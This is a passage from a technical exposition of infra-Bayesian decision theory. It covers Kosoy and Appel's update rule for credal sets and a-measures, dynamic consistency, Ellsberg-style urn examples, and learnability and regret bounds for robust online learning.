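Transparent boxes do not always cause trouble either. In another version of the problem, Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the best policy is to one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one. Omega cannot show this agent an empty box without being proved wrong, so the agent sees a full one and gets $1,001,000. Nirvana handles this version correctly. According to Kosoy and Appel, perfect predictors cause no problem when an agent accepts a worse result in a bad situation to prevent that situation,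 but they do when it must accept a worse result in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent from ever reaching it.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems* gives a version of pseudocausality that one can check by listing policies. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with π* is also optimal. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails this test. One optimal policy is to one-box only when the box is full. Always two-boxing is not optimal, but its outcome, two-boxing with an empty box for $1, is consistent with that policy. The other optimal policy fails in the same way. When a problem passes the test, policies that become optimal for the agent's model as discounting vanishes also become optimal for the problem itself.

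Kosoy described pseudocausality to Filan as a fairness condition. Some fairness condition is necessary because one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. Pseudocausality allows the environment to punish an agent for what it would do in other circumstances, unless those circumstances have probability zero. Kosoy was unsure whether this is the right limit.

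## Updating on an observation

An agent with an optimal policy never has to revise its beliefs, because the policy already gives an action for every history. Finding such a policy in advance can take too much computation, so planning again after each observation is often more practical. The agent then needs a new belief that accounts for the observation.

Bayes' rule gives an update for a single distribution, but sets of distributions have many competing update rules. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that none of these should be called "the" update. The obvious rule is to condition every distribution in the set separately, but this can make an agent reverse its own earlier plan, so Kosoy and Appel use a different rule.

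### The rule

Suppose the agent learns that the outcome lies in an event L. Let g be the payoff that each outcome outside L would have brought, given what the agent planned to do there. For every a-measure (m, b) in its belief, the agent does two things:

1. It keeps only the weight that m places on L.
2. It adds to b the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes, which is g summed or integrated over them with the weights in m.

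The agent then normalises the whole set so that the constant payoffs 0 and 1 have lower expectations 0 and 1, respectively. It subtracts the set's lower expectation of 0 from every constant b, then divides all weights and constants by the resulting lower expectation of 1.

In the running example, let L be {x1, x2}, so the agent learns that y did not happen. Bet A pays 1 on x1, and bet B pays 1 on x2. The agent may also hold something that pays out on y. The table shows how the update changes p and q, listing the weights on x1 and x2 and then the constant.

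| | If y is worth 0 | If y is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| p after steps 1 and 2 | 0.6, 0.2; b = 0 | 0.6, 0.2; b = 0.2 |
| q after steps 1 and 2 | 0.1, 0.3; b = 0 | 0.1, 0.3; b = 0.6 |
| Lower expectations of 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 1 |
| p after normalising | 1.5, 0.5; b = 0 | 0.75, 0.25; b = 0 |
| q after normalising | 0.25, 0.75; b = 0 | 0.125, 0.375; b = 0.5 |

The two bets then have these values:

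| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Each distribution conditioned separately | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y worth 0, before the observation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| y worth 0, after the update | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| y worth 1, before the observation | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| y worth 1, after the update | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Conditioning p and q separately gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which makes the bets equal whatever y is worth. Under Kosoy and Appel's rule, the bet that was better before the observation is still better after it.

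When y is worth 0, the two methods differ only in the denominator. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* describes the infra-Bayesian rule in this case as basically Bayes' theorem applied to each distribution, with a shared scaling factor. Separate conditioning divides p's weights by 0.8 and q's by 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian rule divides both by 0.4. Using the same divisor preserves the information that p made the observation twice as likely as q did.

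Losing that information can lead the agent to switch to a worse plan. Suppose y is worth 0 and B yields only 0.9. Before the observation, B is worth 0.18 and A is worth 0.1, so the agent plans to choose B. With separate conditioning, B is worth 0.225 after the observation and A is worth 0.25, so the agent switches to A, even though A had the lower guarantee before the observation.

Separate conditioning has its own consistency property. It assigns a bet the value v such that the bet plus a payment of v if y happens was worth v before the observation. For both A and B, v is 0.25. But this values y at v rather than at what the agent would have received if y had happened.

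### Why later choices agree with earlier ones

Write (f, g) for the payoff that equals f on L and g elsewhere. Steps 1 and 2 split the value of this payoff under an a-measure into a part from L and a constant, without changing the total. The lower expectation of f after these steps is therefore h(f, g), the value of the combined payoff before the observation. Normalising gives

h_L(f) = (h(f, g) − h(0, g)) / (h(1, g) − h(0, g)).

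Only h(f, g) depends on f, so if the denominator is positive, the update preserves the ranking of payoffs, including ties. The argument uses addition, an infimum and division by a positive number. It involves no limits, and the set of a-measures need not be closed or convex.

This property is called dynamic consistency. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5 states it for sequential problems, in which the agent observes a history and compares ways of continuing. Each continuation, combined with what the policy does elsewhere, has its own set of a-measures. Normalising each set separately would make their values incomparable, so they use one shift and one scaling factor for all continuations. The factor is the highest pre-observation value that any continuation achieves if everything after the history is worth 1, minus the pre-observation value if everything after it is worth 0. The shift and factor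 cancel out of every comparison, as they do above.

Topology is relevant to two other claims. One is that some continuation attains the best value in that factor, and the other is that the updated belief function still satisfies the conditions for a hypothesis, such as Hausdorff continuity. With a finite horizon and finite alphabets, there are finitely many continuations to compare and Hausdorff continuity is automatic.

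Counterfactual mugging shows what the constant b contributes even without Knightian uncertainty. Omega asks for $100 after heads, and after tails gives $10,000 to an agent it predicts would have paid. In dollars and before normalising, once the coin has landed heads, the policy of paying has weight 1/2 on the heads branch and a constant of 10,000/2 = $5,000 from tails, so its value is −50 + 5,000 = $4,950. Refusing has a payoff of 0 and a constant of 0. The agent still prefers to pay, as it did before the coin flip. An agent that discarded the tails branch would compare −$100 with $0 and refuse.

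Updating twice also gives the same result as updating once on both observations, provided the agent uses the same g throughout. Each update shifts and rescales the value of the combined payoff. The final shift and scale must give a constant payoff of 0 the value 0 and a constant payoff of 1 the value 1, so the order of the observations does not matter.

### Why a set of probabilities is not enough

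Kosoy has credited the update rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who treated beliefs as rankings of actions and did not use a-measures. Their rules also fix a payoff for the event that did not happen. Wang (2003) describes a restriction they found for Choquet expected utility, a theory that values payoffs using probabilities that need not be additive. The updated preferences fit the same theory only if the rule assumes that the unrealised event would have brought either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. These two assumptions correspond to the two columns of the worked example. Infradistributions also allow payoffs in between. If y is worth 0.5, for instance, A is worth 0.5 after the update and B is worth 1/3.

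*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives a problem that shows why an agent needs to consider the unrealised event. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball will be drawn, and the agent thinks the probability that it is red could be anything from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, will bet on black or red.

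If yellow pays nothing, betting on black is worth 1/3 beforehand and betting on red is worth 1/4. If yellow pays 1 whichever bet the agent makes, black is worth 7/12 and red is worth 2/3, because the agent knows the probability of "red or yellow" but not that of "black or yellow". The agent therefore plans to bet on black in the first case and red in the second. Many people make the same choices in Daniel Ellsberg's original version of the problem, which has no intermediate observation.

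Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the case where yellow pays nothing looks identical to the case where yellow pays 1. Separate conditioning values black at 4/9 and red at 3/7 in both cases, so the agent bets on black even when it had planned to bet on red. Kosoy and Appel's rule, applied to the urn, values black at 4/7 and red at 3/7 if yellow pays nothing, and black at 4/9 and red at 5/9 if yellow pays 1, so the agent keeps to its plan in both cases.

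Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule for updating one plain set of probabilities to another always preserves the whole ordering of the available options. In their example, yellow pays 1, and the agent can choose any payoffs a on black and b on red with 4a + 3b ≤ 29. The pair (5, 3) is among the best choices beforehand. For payoffs that are at least as high on black as on red, the worst distribution in the updated set is the one that makes black least likely. For (5, 3) to remain a best choice, that lowest probability of black must be exactly 4/7. If it were lower, (4.25, 4) would beat (5, 3) after the update, and if it were higher, (5.75, 2) would. But with 4/7, the option (6.75, 0) is worth about 3.86 and (4, 3) about 3.57, although the two tied beforehand.

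Before the observation, the two options had different worst-case distributions. Option (4, 3) does worst when red is least likely, and (6.75, 0) does worst when red is most likely. A-measures can preserve this difference because each has its own total weight and constant.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep sets of probabilities and require only that the option the agent chose beforehand is still optimal. They let the updated set depend on the available options. If yellow pays nothing, they keep only distributions that make black at least as likely as red. If yellow pays 1, they keep only those that make red at least as likely as black. A 50–50 belief would work in both cases here, but not if the agent has a third option that pays 19/36 on either colour. The probability of black must then be at least 19/36 if yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 if yellow pays 1. Kosoy and Appel's rule depends on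 g but not on the available options.

### Weighing several hypotheses

An agent can assign prior probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is itself an infradistribution. If hypothesis i has functional h_i and prior probability ζ_i, the combined belief gives f the value Σ ζ_i h_i(f). Theorem 6 of Kosoy and Appel's work on inframeasures is the analogue of Bayes' rule for this case. Updating the combined belief gives the same result as updating each hypothesis separately and multiplying its prior probability by

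P_i = h_i(1, g) − h_i(0, g),

then rescaling the products to add up to 1. The proof consists of substituting the sum into the update formula.

P_i is the probability of L for an ordinary distribution, but for a credal set it depends on g. If the excluded outcomes are worth 0, P_i is the lowest probability that any member assigns to L, and if they are worth 1, it is the highest. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the belief in the running example and 1/2 to the hypothesis that all three outcomes are equally likely. The equal-likelihood hypothesis has P = 2/3 in either case, while the running example's belief has P = 0.4 if y is worth 0 and 0.8 if y is worth 1. The observation therefore changes the weight of the running example's belief from 1/2 to 0.375 if y is worth 0, and to about 0.545 if y is worth 1.

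The same evidence can thus count for or against a hypothesis, depending on the agent's payoffs. These weights are better understood as measures of the agent's stake in L under each hypothesis than as degrees of belief. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, g cancels and the weights are ordinary posterior probabilities.

### Events with sharp edges

The algebra works for any event, but the theory defines a belief by its values on continuous payoffs. The combined payoff (f, g) may jump at the boundary of L even when f and g are continuous, so L must be clopen to guarantee that the combined payoff is continuous.

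The restriction exists because two sets of distributions can have the same lower expectation for every continuous payoff but different lowest probabilities for a sharp event. One example is the set of distributions that each put all their probability on one of the dial readings 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. Closing this set reduces the lowest probability of "the dial shows more than 0.5" from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the lower expectation of any continuous payoff. The functional therefore does not determine how to update on this event.

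With finite alphabets, the restriction to clopen events never prevents an agent from updating on what it has observed, even over an infinite horizon. At any time the agent has observed a finite history, which defines a clopen event. By compactness, the clopen events are exactly those that are settled by some fixed time. "The red light never comes on" is not clopen, but no agent ever finishes observing it. If the horizon is also finite, every event is clopen.

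For continuous quantities, Kosoy and Appel use fuzzy events. A fuzzy event is a continuous function L that gives, for each outcome, the probability that it would have produced the observation. If f is the payoff when the observation occurs and g is the payoff when it does not, the combined payoff is Lf + (1 − L)g, which is continuous. The construction adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the observation occurred and updates on "yes", which is a clopen event in the enlarged space.

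Fuzzy events are also useful in finite problems, where they describe noisy sensors. Suppose a sensor reports "not y" with probability 0.9 if the outcome is x1 or x2, and with probability 0.2 if it is y. If y and the absence of a report are both worth 0, then before normalising, A is worth 0.09, B is worth 0.18 and the constant payoff 1 is worth 0.48. Dividing by 0.48 gives the values after the report, which are 0.1875 for A and 0.375 for B.

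Updating on an exact reading of a continuous quantity is harder. Each reading may have probability 0, so the agent would have to update on a window around the reading and let the width shrink. The limit would have to exist and be the same for windows of different shapes. Even in ordinary probability, this requires some regularity, such as a continuous density.

Knightian uncertainty adds a further problem, as the following sketch (not from a published source) shows. Suppose a belief consists of two distributions and their mixtures, and the expected payoff from readings outside the window is 0.3 under the first and 0.4 under the second. If the window has probability at most 0.01 under both, the first distribution is the worst case whatever happens inside the window, so the second has no influence on the updated belief. If the two expected payoffs from outside the window are equal, both distributions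 matter, in proportion to their densities at the reading. An arbitrarily small change in g can therefore change the limiting belief abruptly. Kosoy and Appel later proved an analogue of the disintegration theorem, the classical result that provides conditional probabilities for exact values, but their version applies more narrowly.

If the instrument shows two decimal places, the agent can avoid the limit by treating the displayed digits as its observation. Only finitely many displays are possible, and each is a clopen event.

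### Closing the set afterwards

Kosoy and Appel's definition of the update also takes the closure of the new set. They show that the closure is unnecessary when the minimal points have bounded total weight. These points then lie in a compact set, and because the update is continuous, it maps that set to another compact set. Credal sets always satisfy the condition because their members have total weight 1.

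Without the bound, closure can matter even with three outcomes. Take the a-measures with b = 0, weight 1/2 on x2, weight u on x1 and weight v on y, where uv is at least 1/16. Together they value a payoff at

h(f) = f(x2)/2 + √(f(x1) f(y))/2.

This example is not from a published source. The set is closed, and u can be arbitrarily close to 0 if v is large enough, but u cannot equal 0. If y is worth 0, the update discards v, so the weights on x1 include every positive number but not their limit, 0. Adding this limit restores the canonical form without changing any lower expectation, so it cannot affect a choice.

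If a credal set has finitely many extreme points, the agent can update only those points, because the steps before normalising are linear and create no new extreme points. Aryal and colleagues use this in their program.

### When the scaling factor is zero

The update fails if h(1, g) = h(0, g), because normalising would divide by zero. For a single distribution, this happens when the observation has probability 0. For a set of distributions, it can happen even when only some members give the observation probability 0.

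Suppose we replace q in the running example with a distribution s that gives y probability 1. If y is worth 0, every bet on x1 or x2 was worth 0 before the observation, since s might be true. The scaling factor is then 0, so Kosoy and Appel's rule gives no belief after the agent learns that y did not happen. Every other distribution between p and s gives x1 three times the probability of x2, so conditioning each of these separately would value A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. If y is worth 1, the scaling factor is 0.8 and the rule gives the same values.

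This failure can occur even in finite settings, and removing s from the set does not prevent it. Every remaining distribution gives L a positive probability, but the infimum of those probabilities is still 0. Hanany and Klibanoff consider only events to which every distribution in the set gives positive probability. If the credal set is closed and the event is clopen, that condition guarantees a positive scaling factor, because the factor is at least the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives the event.

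When the factor is 0, the agent's earlier preferences don't determine what it should do after the observation, because it was indifferent between all its options there. A prior over several hypotheses can still determine its choice. If the agent gives probability 0.99 to this belief and 0.01 to p alone, the first hypothesis gets weight 0 after the observation, so the agent chooses A using p alone. Kosoy and Appel consider this desirable because the agent ignores hypotheses under which its choices make no difference. It also means that a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 can determine everything the agent does.

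A scaling factor close to 0 causes a milder problem. Caprio and colleagues treat the continuity of an update rule as a property that needs its own proof, and here a short calculation provides one. If two beliefs differ by at most δ in the value of any payoff, their updated values differ by at most 4δ/D, where D is the scaling factor of either belief. With δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 for D = 0.4, but it is 1 for D = 0.004, which guarantees nothing.

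### The plan for what did not happen

One might object that what the agent would have received if y had happened is irrelevant once it knows that y did not happen. The rule also seems to require too much, because the agent has to know what it would have done and received in every branch it did not reach. Kosoy and Appel agree that real agents do not know their whole policy and present the requirement as part of a theoretical ideal.

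Hanany and Klibanoff's urn shows that some such requirement is unavoidable if an agent is to choose as people do in Ellsberg's problem and also keep to its plans. An agent that ignores what yellow would have paid must make the same bet in both cases, although it planned different ones. If yellow pays 1, an agent that conditions each distribution separately will bet on black, a plan worth 7/12, whereas betting on red without the observation is worth 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/12 beforehand not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

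The agent needs less memory than the objection implies, because it can forget the excluded branch once it has computed the constants. In the running example, it has to remember one number for p and one for q. If a predictor makes the other branch depend on the agent's current choice, as in counterfactual mugging, the agent needs such numbers for each continuation.

An estimate of g is also often good enough. For a credal set, if the estimate is wrong by at most δ in every excluded outcome, the agent's choice, as valued before the observation, is worth at most 2δ less than the best one. In the running example, the agent should choose B if y is worth less than 0.25 and A if it is worth more. If y is worth 0.3 but the agent estimates 0.2, it chooses B, which is worth 0.26, instead of A, which is worth 0.28.

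In some problems g does not affect the choice. Two examples are problems with a single distribution and the tiger conservation problem, where the worst case for each year does not depend on what happens in other branches. In such problems, an agent can condition each distribution separately and still keep to its plan.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether an agent should defer to its earlier self. In the running example with y worth 1, A was attractive partly because it hedged against y, since q makes x1 unlikely but y likely. After the observation there is nothing left to hedge, and an agent that cared only about guarantees from then on could reasonably consider A and B equal. Kosoy wants consistency because regret measures performance from the agent's starting point, so an algorithm meant to have low regret should keep evaluating its choices from there. Kosoy also accepts that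 an earlier self may have good reason to trust a later self's judgement over its own, for instance if the later self has had more time to think.

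## Learning a class of hypotheses

An agent that updates consistently keeps to the plan it would have made at the start, so its results depend on the hypotheses and the prior it started with. In learning theory, the question is whether such an agent eventually does about as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the beginning. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel proved that an optimal agent does, provided that some agent can. Their proof uses very little topology, but the result concerns a limit and gives no bound for any particular number of steps. Their later papers bound the loss after a fixed number of rounds.

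### Regret and learnability

Let V_i(π) be the worst-case value of policy π under hypothesis i, for a utility with discount factor γ. The regret of π under hypothesis i is

R_i(π) = sup V_i(π′) − V_i(π),

where the supremum runs over all policies π′. Regret is the worst-case value the agent gives up by not knowing that hypothesis i is true. It lies between 0 and 1 because utility does.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose a policy π_γ for each discount factor γ so that, under every hypothesis in the class, the regret of π_γ tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true.

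For example, suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other always gives 0. The agent can pull lever 1 first and switch to lever 2 for good if it gets nothing. Its regret is 0 if lever 1 is the good one. If lever 2 is the good one, the agent loses only the first reward, so its regret is 1 − γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The regret goes to 0 in both cases as γ approaches 1, so the class is learnable.

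When hypotheses leave some of the environment's behaviour unspecified, low regret gives a guarantee even if the true environment is not in the class. If the environment satisfies hypothesis i, the agent's expected utility is at least the best worst-case value under i minus the regret. An environment can satisfy several hypotheses, and the guarantee then comes from the most favourable one, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. The hypothesis that every other bit is 0 guarantees an average of about 1/2. If three of every four bits are 0 and the class contains a hypothesis that says so, the guarantee rises to about 3/4. If the class has no such hypothesis, the guarantee stays at about 1/2, however regular the bits are.

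### Why an optimal policy learns

A prior gives each hypothesis a positive weight ζ_i, and the weights add up to 1. A policy π is optimal for this prior if it maximises Σ ζ_i V_i(π), the weighted average of its worst-case values under each hypothesis. By Proposition 12 of the 2020 work, if a countable class is learnable, every family of policies optimal for such a prior learns it. Gelb's Proposition 3 is the version for crisp causal laws, and *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* has the classical version for ordinary environments.

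The proof works with the average regret,

A(π) = Σ ζ_i R_i(π) = Σ ζ_i sup V_i(π′) − Σ ζ_i V_i(π).

The first sum on the right does not depend on π, so a policy that maximises value under the prior also minimises average regret.

Because the class is learnable, some family π_γ has regret tending to 0 under each hypothesis. Its average regret also tends to 0, but this needs an argument when there are infinitely many hypotheses, because regret may fall more slowly under some than under others. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and we want an average below 0.0001. Regret is at most 1, so the hypotheses after the fifteenth, whose total weight is about 0.00003, add at most that much to the average. For each of the first fifteen, there is a discount factor beyond which the regret stays below 0.00005. Beyond the largest of these fifteen, the average is below 0.0001.

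Now let π*_γ be optimal for the prior. Its average regret is at most that of π_γ, and no term in the average is negative, so for each hypothesis j

ζ_j R_j(π*_γ) ≤ A(π*_γ) ≤ A(π_γ).

Dividing the average by the weight ζ_j bounds the regret for hypothesis j. For example, if the average is 0.0001 and the weight is 0.01, the regret is at most 0.01. As γ approaches 1, the average tends to 0 while the weight stays fixed, so the regret also tends to 0.

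Any positive weights will do, but they affect how soon the bound becomes useful. For example, a prior that penalises complexity might give a weight of 2^−100 to a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe. The average regret must then fall below about 10^−32 before this argument guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 for that hypothesis.

The class has to be countable because a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. For every n, at most n hypotheses can have weight 1/n or more. A class with one hypothesis for every possible bias of a coin is therefore too large for the theorem. The finite-time results below handle such classes differently.

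### Doing without an exact optimum

The 2020 proof, in Kosoy and Appel's *Proofs Section 2.3*, uses topology only once, to show that there are policies optimal for the prior. For this step it cites the earlier theorem that a best policy exists, which relies on compactness and continuity. The remaining steps are averaging and comparison.

Even that use of topology is avoidable. Suppose π*_γ comes only within δ_γ of the highest value under the prior. Its average regret is then at most A(π_γ) + δ_γ, so

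R_j(π*_γ) ≤ (A(π_γ) + δ_γ)/ζ_j.

This still tends to 0 if δ_γ does, for example when δ_γ = 1 − γ. For any δ_γ > 0, some policy comes within δ_γ of the supremum, by the definition of a supremum. With finite alphabets and discounted reward, planning finitely many steps ahead is enough, in principle, to find one. The conclusion therefore holds without compact spaces or continuous utilities, as long as utility is bounded and the class is learnable.

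The slack must shrink to zero as the agent becomes more patient. If it stays at 0.001, the agent's regret under a hypothesis with weight 0.01 may stay at 0.1.

Gelb's version of the proof has a small gap. Gelb supposes, for contradiction, that the optimal family fails to learn some hypothesis, and then treats the regret under that hypothesis as having a positive limit, but regret that does not tend to 0 need not have a limit. The family contains a separate policy for each γ, so its regret could in principle be 0 at γ = 0.9 and 0.999, 1/2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.9999, and keep alternating. Gelb also moves the limit inside the infinite sum, which requires the regret under every hypothesis to converge.

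Replacing the limit with the limsup repairs the argument. At every γ, the average regret is at least ζ_j times the regret under hypothesis j, so if the optimal family's regret under j has a positive limsup, its average regret does too. But the learning family's average regret tends to 0, so at some γ it is lower than the optimal family's, which contradicts optimality. Neither the 2020 proof nor the one in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* has this gap. The latter divides the average by the weight, as above.

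### One irreversible action

Learnability is defined by a limit as γ approaches 1, so it involves infinity even when no topological question arises. If a family of policies learns the class, it still does so after every policy for γ up to 0.9999 is replaced with an arbitrary one. Learnability therefore implies nothing about an agent with γ = 0.99, whose regret has to be bounded separately or measured, as in the simulations of Aryal and colleagues.

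A class can also fail to be learnable for reasons unrelated to topology. In a version of the lever problem where the first pull locks the agent into that lever forever, the agent gets 1 at every step with the good lever and 0 with the bad one. The example in *Performance guarantees* has the same structure, with a first action that leads to Heaven in one environment and to Hell in the other.

Every deterministic policy now has regret 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, whatever the discount factor. Randomising the first pull can reduce the larger regret to 1/2 at best. The class is therefore not learnable, even though it contains only two environments, neither involves Knightian uncertainty, and only the first action matters. Compactness and continuity hold, and an optimal policy exists for every prior. For example, if lever 1 is good with probability 0.6, the optimal policy is to pull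 lever 1. This policy has an average regret of 0.4, but its regret is 1 if lever 2 is the good one.

With only one round, the original problem and the version with the lock are identical. The original is learnable because the agent can correct a mistake later, and the loss from that mistake shrinks as later rewards gain weight.

Merging the two environments into a single hypothesis, with Knightian uncertainty about which lever is good, makes the class learnable. Both first pulls then have a worst-case value of 0, so every deterministic policy has regret 0 on the class's only hypothesis. But the agent is no better off than before, and it has learned to secure only a value of 0. Assessing a learnability result therefore also requires looking at the values its hypotheses guarantee.

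### Which classes are learnable

Proposition 12 assumes that the class is learnable and gives no test for this. *Performance guarantees* collects some positive results, including that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. The agent uses a policy for the first hypothesis at low γ, switches to a policy for the first two once γ is high enough for that policy to have small regret under both, and continues in this way.

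Classes of infra-bandits are always learnable. An infra-bandit assigns a credal set to each of finitely many arms. Whenever the agent pulls an arm, Murphy may choose any distribution in that arm's set, and the choice may depend on the whole history. The agent can learn by pulling the arm with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often.

Murphy might try to deceive this agent by making a bad arm look good, but that requires giving the agent extra reward first. Suppose arm 1 gives reward 1 with a probability that Murphy can set anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 on each pull, and arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability 0.5. The best worst-case average is then 0.5. If Murphy sets arm 1 to 0.9 for 100 pulls and to 0.4 from then on, the expected average on arm 1 stays above 0.5 for another 400 pulls. When it drops to 0.5, the agent has lost the early extra reward but still has about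 250 from 500 pulls, as much as arm 2 would have given.

The same reasoning works in general. The last time the agent chose any given arm as its favourite, that arm's average was at least as high as the average of the arm with the best guarantee. The agent's total reward therefore falls short of the guarantee only by the losses from exploration, from one pull of each arm, and from random fluctuations, all of which become negligible per round. The argument assumes bounded rewards and finitely many arms, but no topology on the outcomes.

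For environments with a changing state, Kosoy proved that a class is learnable if each hypothesis has finitely many states and is communicating. A hypothesis is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the hypothesis. The lever that locks violates this condition because an agent stuck with the bad lever can never reach the good one. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when such traps are possible.

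### What low regret permits

A policy with zero regret can still be wasteful. In a comment under *Performance guarantees*, Kosoy considers an agent with actions a and b and observations p and q. The agent loses 1 when it sees q, nothing when it sees p, and an extra 0.1 when it takes b. If the agent knows nothing about where the observations come from, always taking a is optimal, but so is taking b after every p and a otherwise. Murphy's worst response to either policy is to show q every time, because showing p would spare the agent a loss of 1 and add a loss of at most 0.1. If the real environment always shows p, the second policy wastes 0.1 at almost every step.

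A richer class of hypotheses rules out more of this behaviour. *Performance guarantees* uses a sequence that is 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 1 for each 1 in the sequence, and a policy adds an avoidable loss of 0.1 at every step for as long as it sees this sequence. A classical agent whose hypotheses are all finite-state environments can follow this policy and still have low regret, because all its hypotheses assign the sequence a vanishingly small probability.

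If we add the hypothesis that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0 and the others may be anything, Murphy can impose a cost of 2/3 per step by making all the other bits 1. The square-free sequence also satisfies this hypothesis. On that sequence, the flawed policy costs about 0.71 per step, with about 0.61 from the ones and 0.1 from the flaw. Its regret under the hypothesis is therefore about 0.04, so an agent that learns the class cannot keep the flaw. This partial description of the sequence is enough to rule out a flaw that costs more than about 0.06 per step.

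It is unknown how detailed the hypotheses must be to prevent such failures in realistic environments. *Performance guarantees* concludes that the general guarantees so far are weak but better than the classical ones. Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would follow a good policy for some hypothesis that fits its observations, and that nothing would lead it to waste reward in this way. That is plausible, but the regret bound alone does not imply it.

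### Regret after a fixed number of rounds

A regret bound for T rounds is an explicit function of T. Such bounds are well established for ordinary bandits. With 10 arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the standard UCB algorithm has a total expected regret of at most 8√(10 T ln T) + 30. This is about 0.77 per round for T = 10,000 and 0.09 for T = 1,000,000. The algorithm learns in the limit, but the bound is still weak at 10,000 rounds.

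*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began the corresponding theory for credal sets. In its setting, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and an adversary picks a distribution from it on every round. For hypotheses defined by linear constraints, the thesis gives an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. It also proves lower bounds for some special cases.

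Appel and Kosoy extended this to a general framework. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set of observations to each action, and the reward is a known function of the action and the observation, with values between 0 and 1. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under M. The regret after T rounds is

T · max f(a) − (expected total reward),

for the least favourable environment consistent with M. That environment may change its behaviour from round to round in response to the history. An "action" can also be a whole policy for an episode of several steps, which brings reinforcement learning into the framework.

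Regret here is measured against the worst-case value, whereas research on adversarial learning usually measures it against the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which the latter kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

They count a class as learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^p under every hypothesis, with a single p below 1 and a single bound for the whole class. The 2020 definition set no common limit on how long learning could take under different hypotheses. For example, suppose exactly one of infinitely many arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An agent that tries the arms in order eventually finds the good one, so the class is learnable in the 2020 sense. No single bound covers all the hypotheses, because after T rounds nearly all the arms are still untried.

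The learner does no better in a finite version with a million arms and a thousand rounds. For any algorithm, some arm has at most a one in a thousand chance of being tried. If that is the good arm, the expected regret is at least 999 out of 1,000.

### How the 2025 bound works

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates how the environment behaves and uses the estimate to choose a probability distribution over actions. A good distribution either yields nearly as much reward as the true hypothesis guarantees or produces evidence that the estimate is wrong. The decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues, is roughly the largest regret the learner may face, even with the best distribution, under hypotheses that its actions would not distinguish from the estimate to within a tolerance ε.

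In the problem with a million arms, suppose the estimate is that no arm pays. Whatever distribution the learner uses, at least one arm has probability at most one in a million of being pulled. The hypothesis that this arm pays 1 is practically indistinguishable from the estimate, and the regret under it is 1. The coefficient for ε = 0.001 is therefore 1, the maximum.

With credal sets, "indistinguishable" has to be one-sided. A hypothesis is close to the estimate if its credal set contains a distribution close to the estimate, since that distribution could have produced the same data. The set may also contain many other distributions.

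The main bound is

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient, β bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and a true hypothesis, and α bounds how much the reward predicted by the estimates exceeds the reward the environment gives. Each bound fails with probability at most δ.

The proof uses only finite sums. It splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is the difference between the reward the estimate predicts and the reward the environment delivers, and these differences add up to at most α. The second is the difference between the value the true hypothesis guarantees and the reward the estimate predicts. This difference is at most dec(ε) if the squared distance between the estimate and the hypothesis is at most ε², and at most k · dec(ε) if the squared distance is kε². Since the squared distances add up to at most β = Tε²,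 the second differences add up to at most 2T · dec(ε). The term 2Tδ covers the cases in which a bound fails.

Ordinary learning theory does not need a separate term for overestimation, because an accurate estimate cannot be much too high, whereas with credal sets it can. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is 0.1 too high on every pull.

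To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy use an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate is far from it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the estimate is too high. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would eventually hold more than this total, which is impossible, so neither error can keep accumulating.

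For a finite class of N hypotheses, this gives β = ln(2N/δ) and α = √T (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For N = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, ε about 0.0038 and α about 5,400. If the coefficient at this ε is no larger than ε, the total regret is at most about 15,000, or 0.015 per round.

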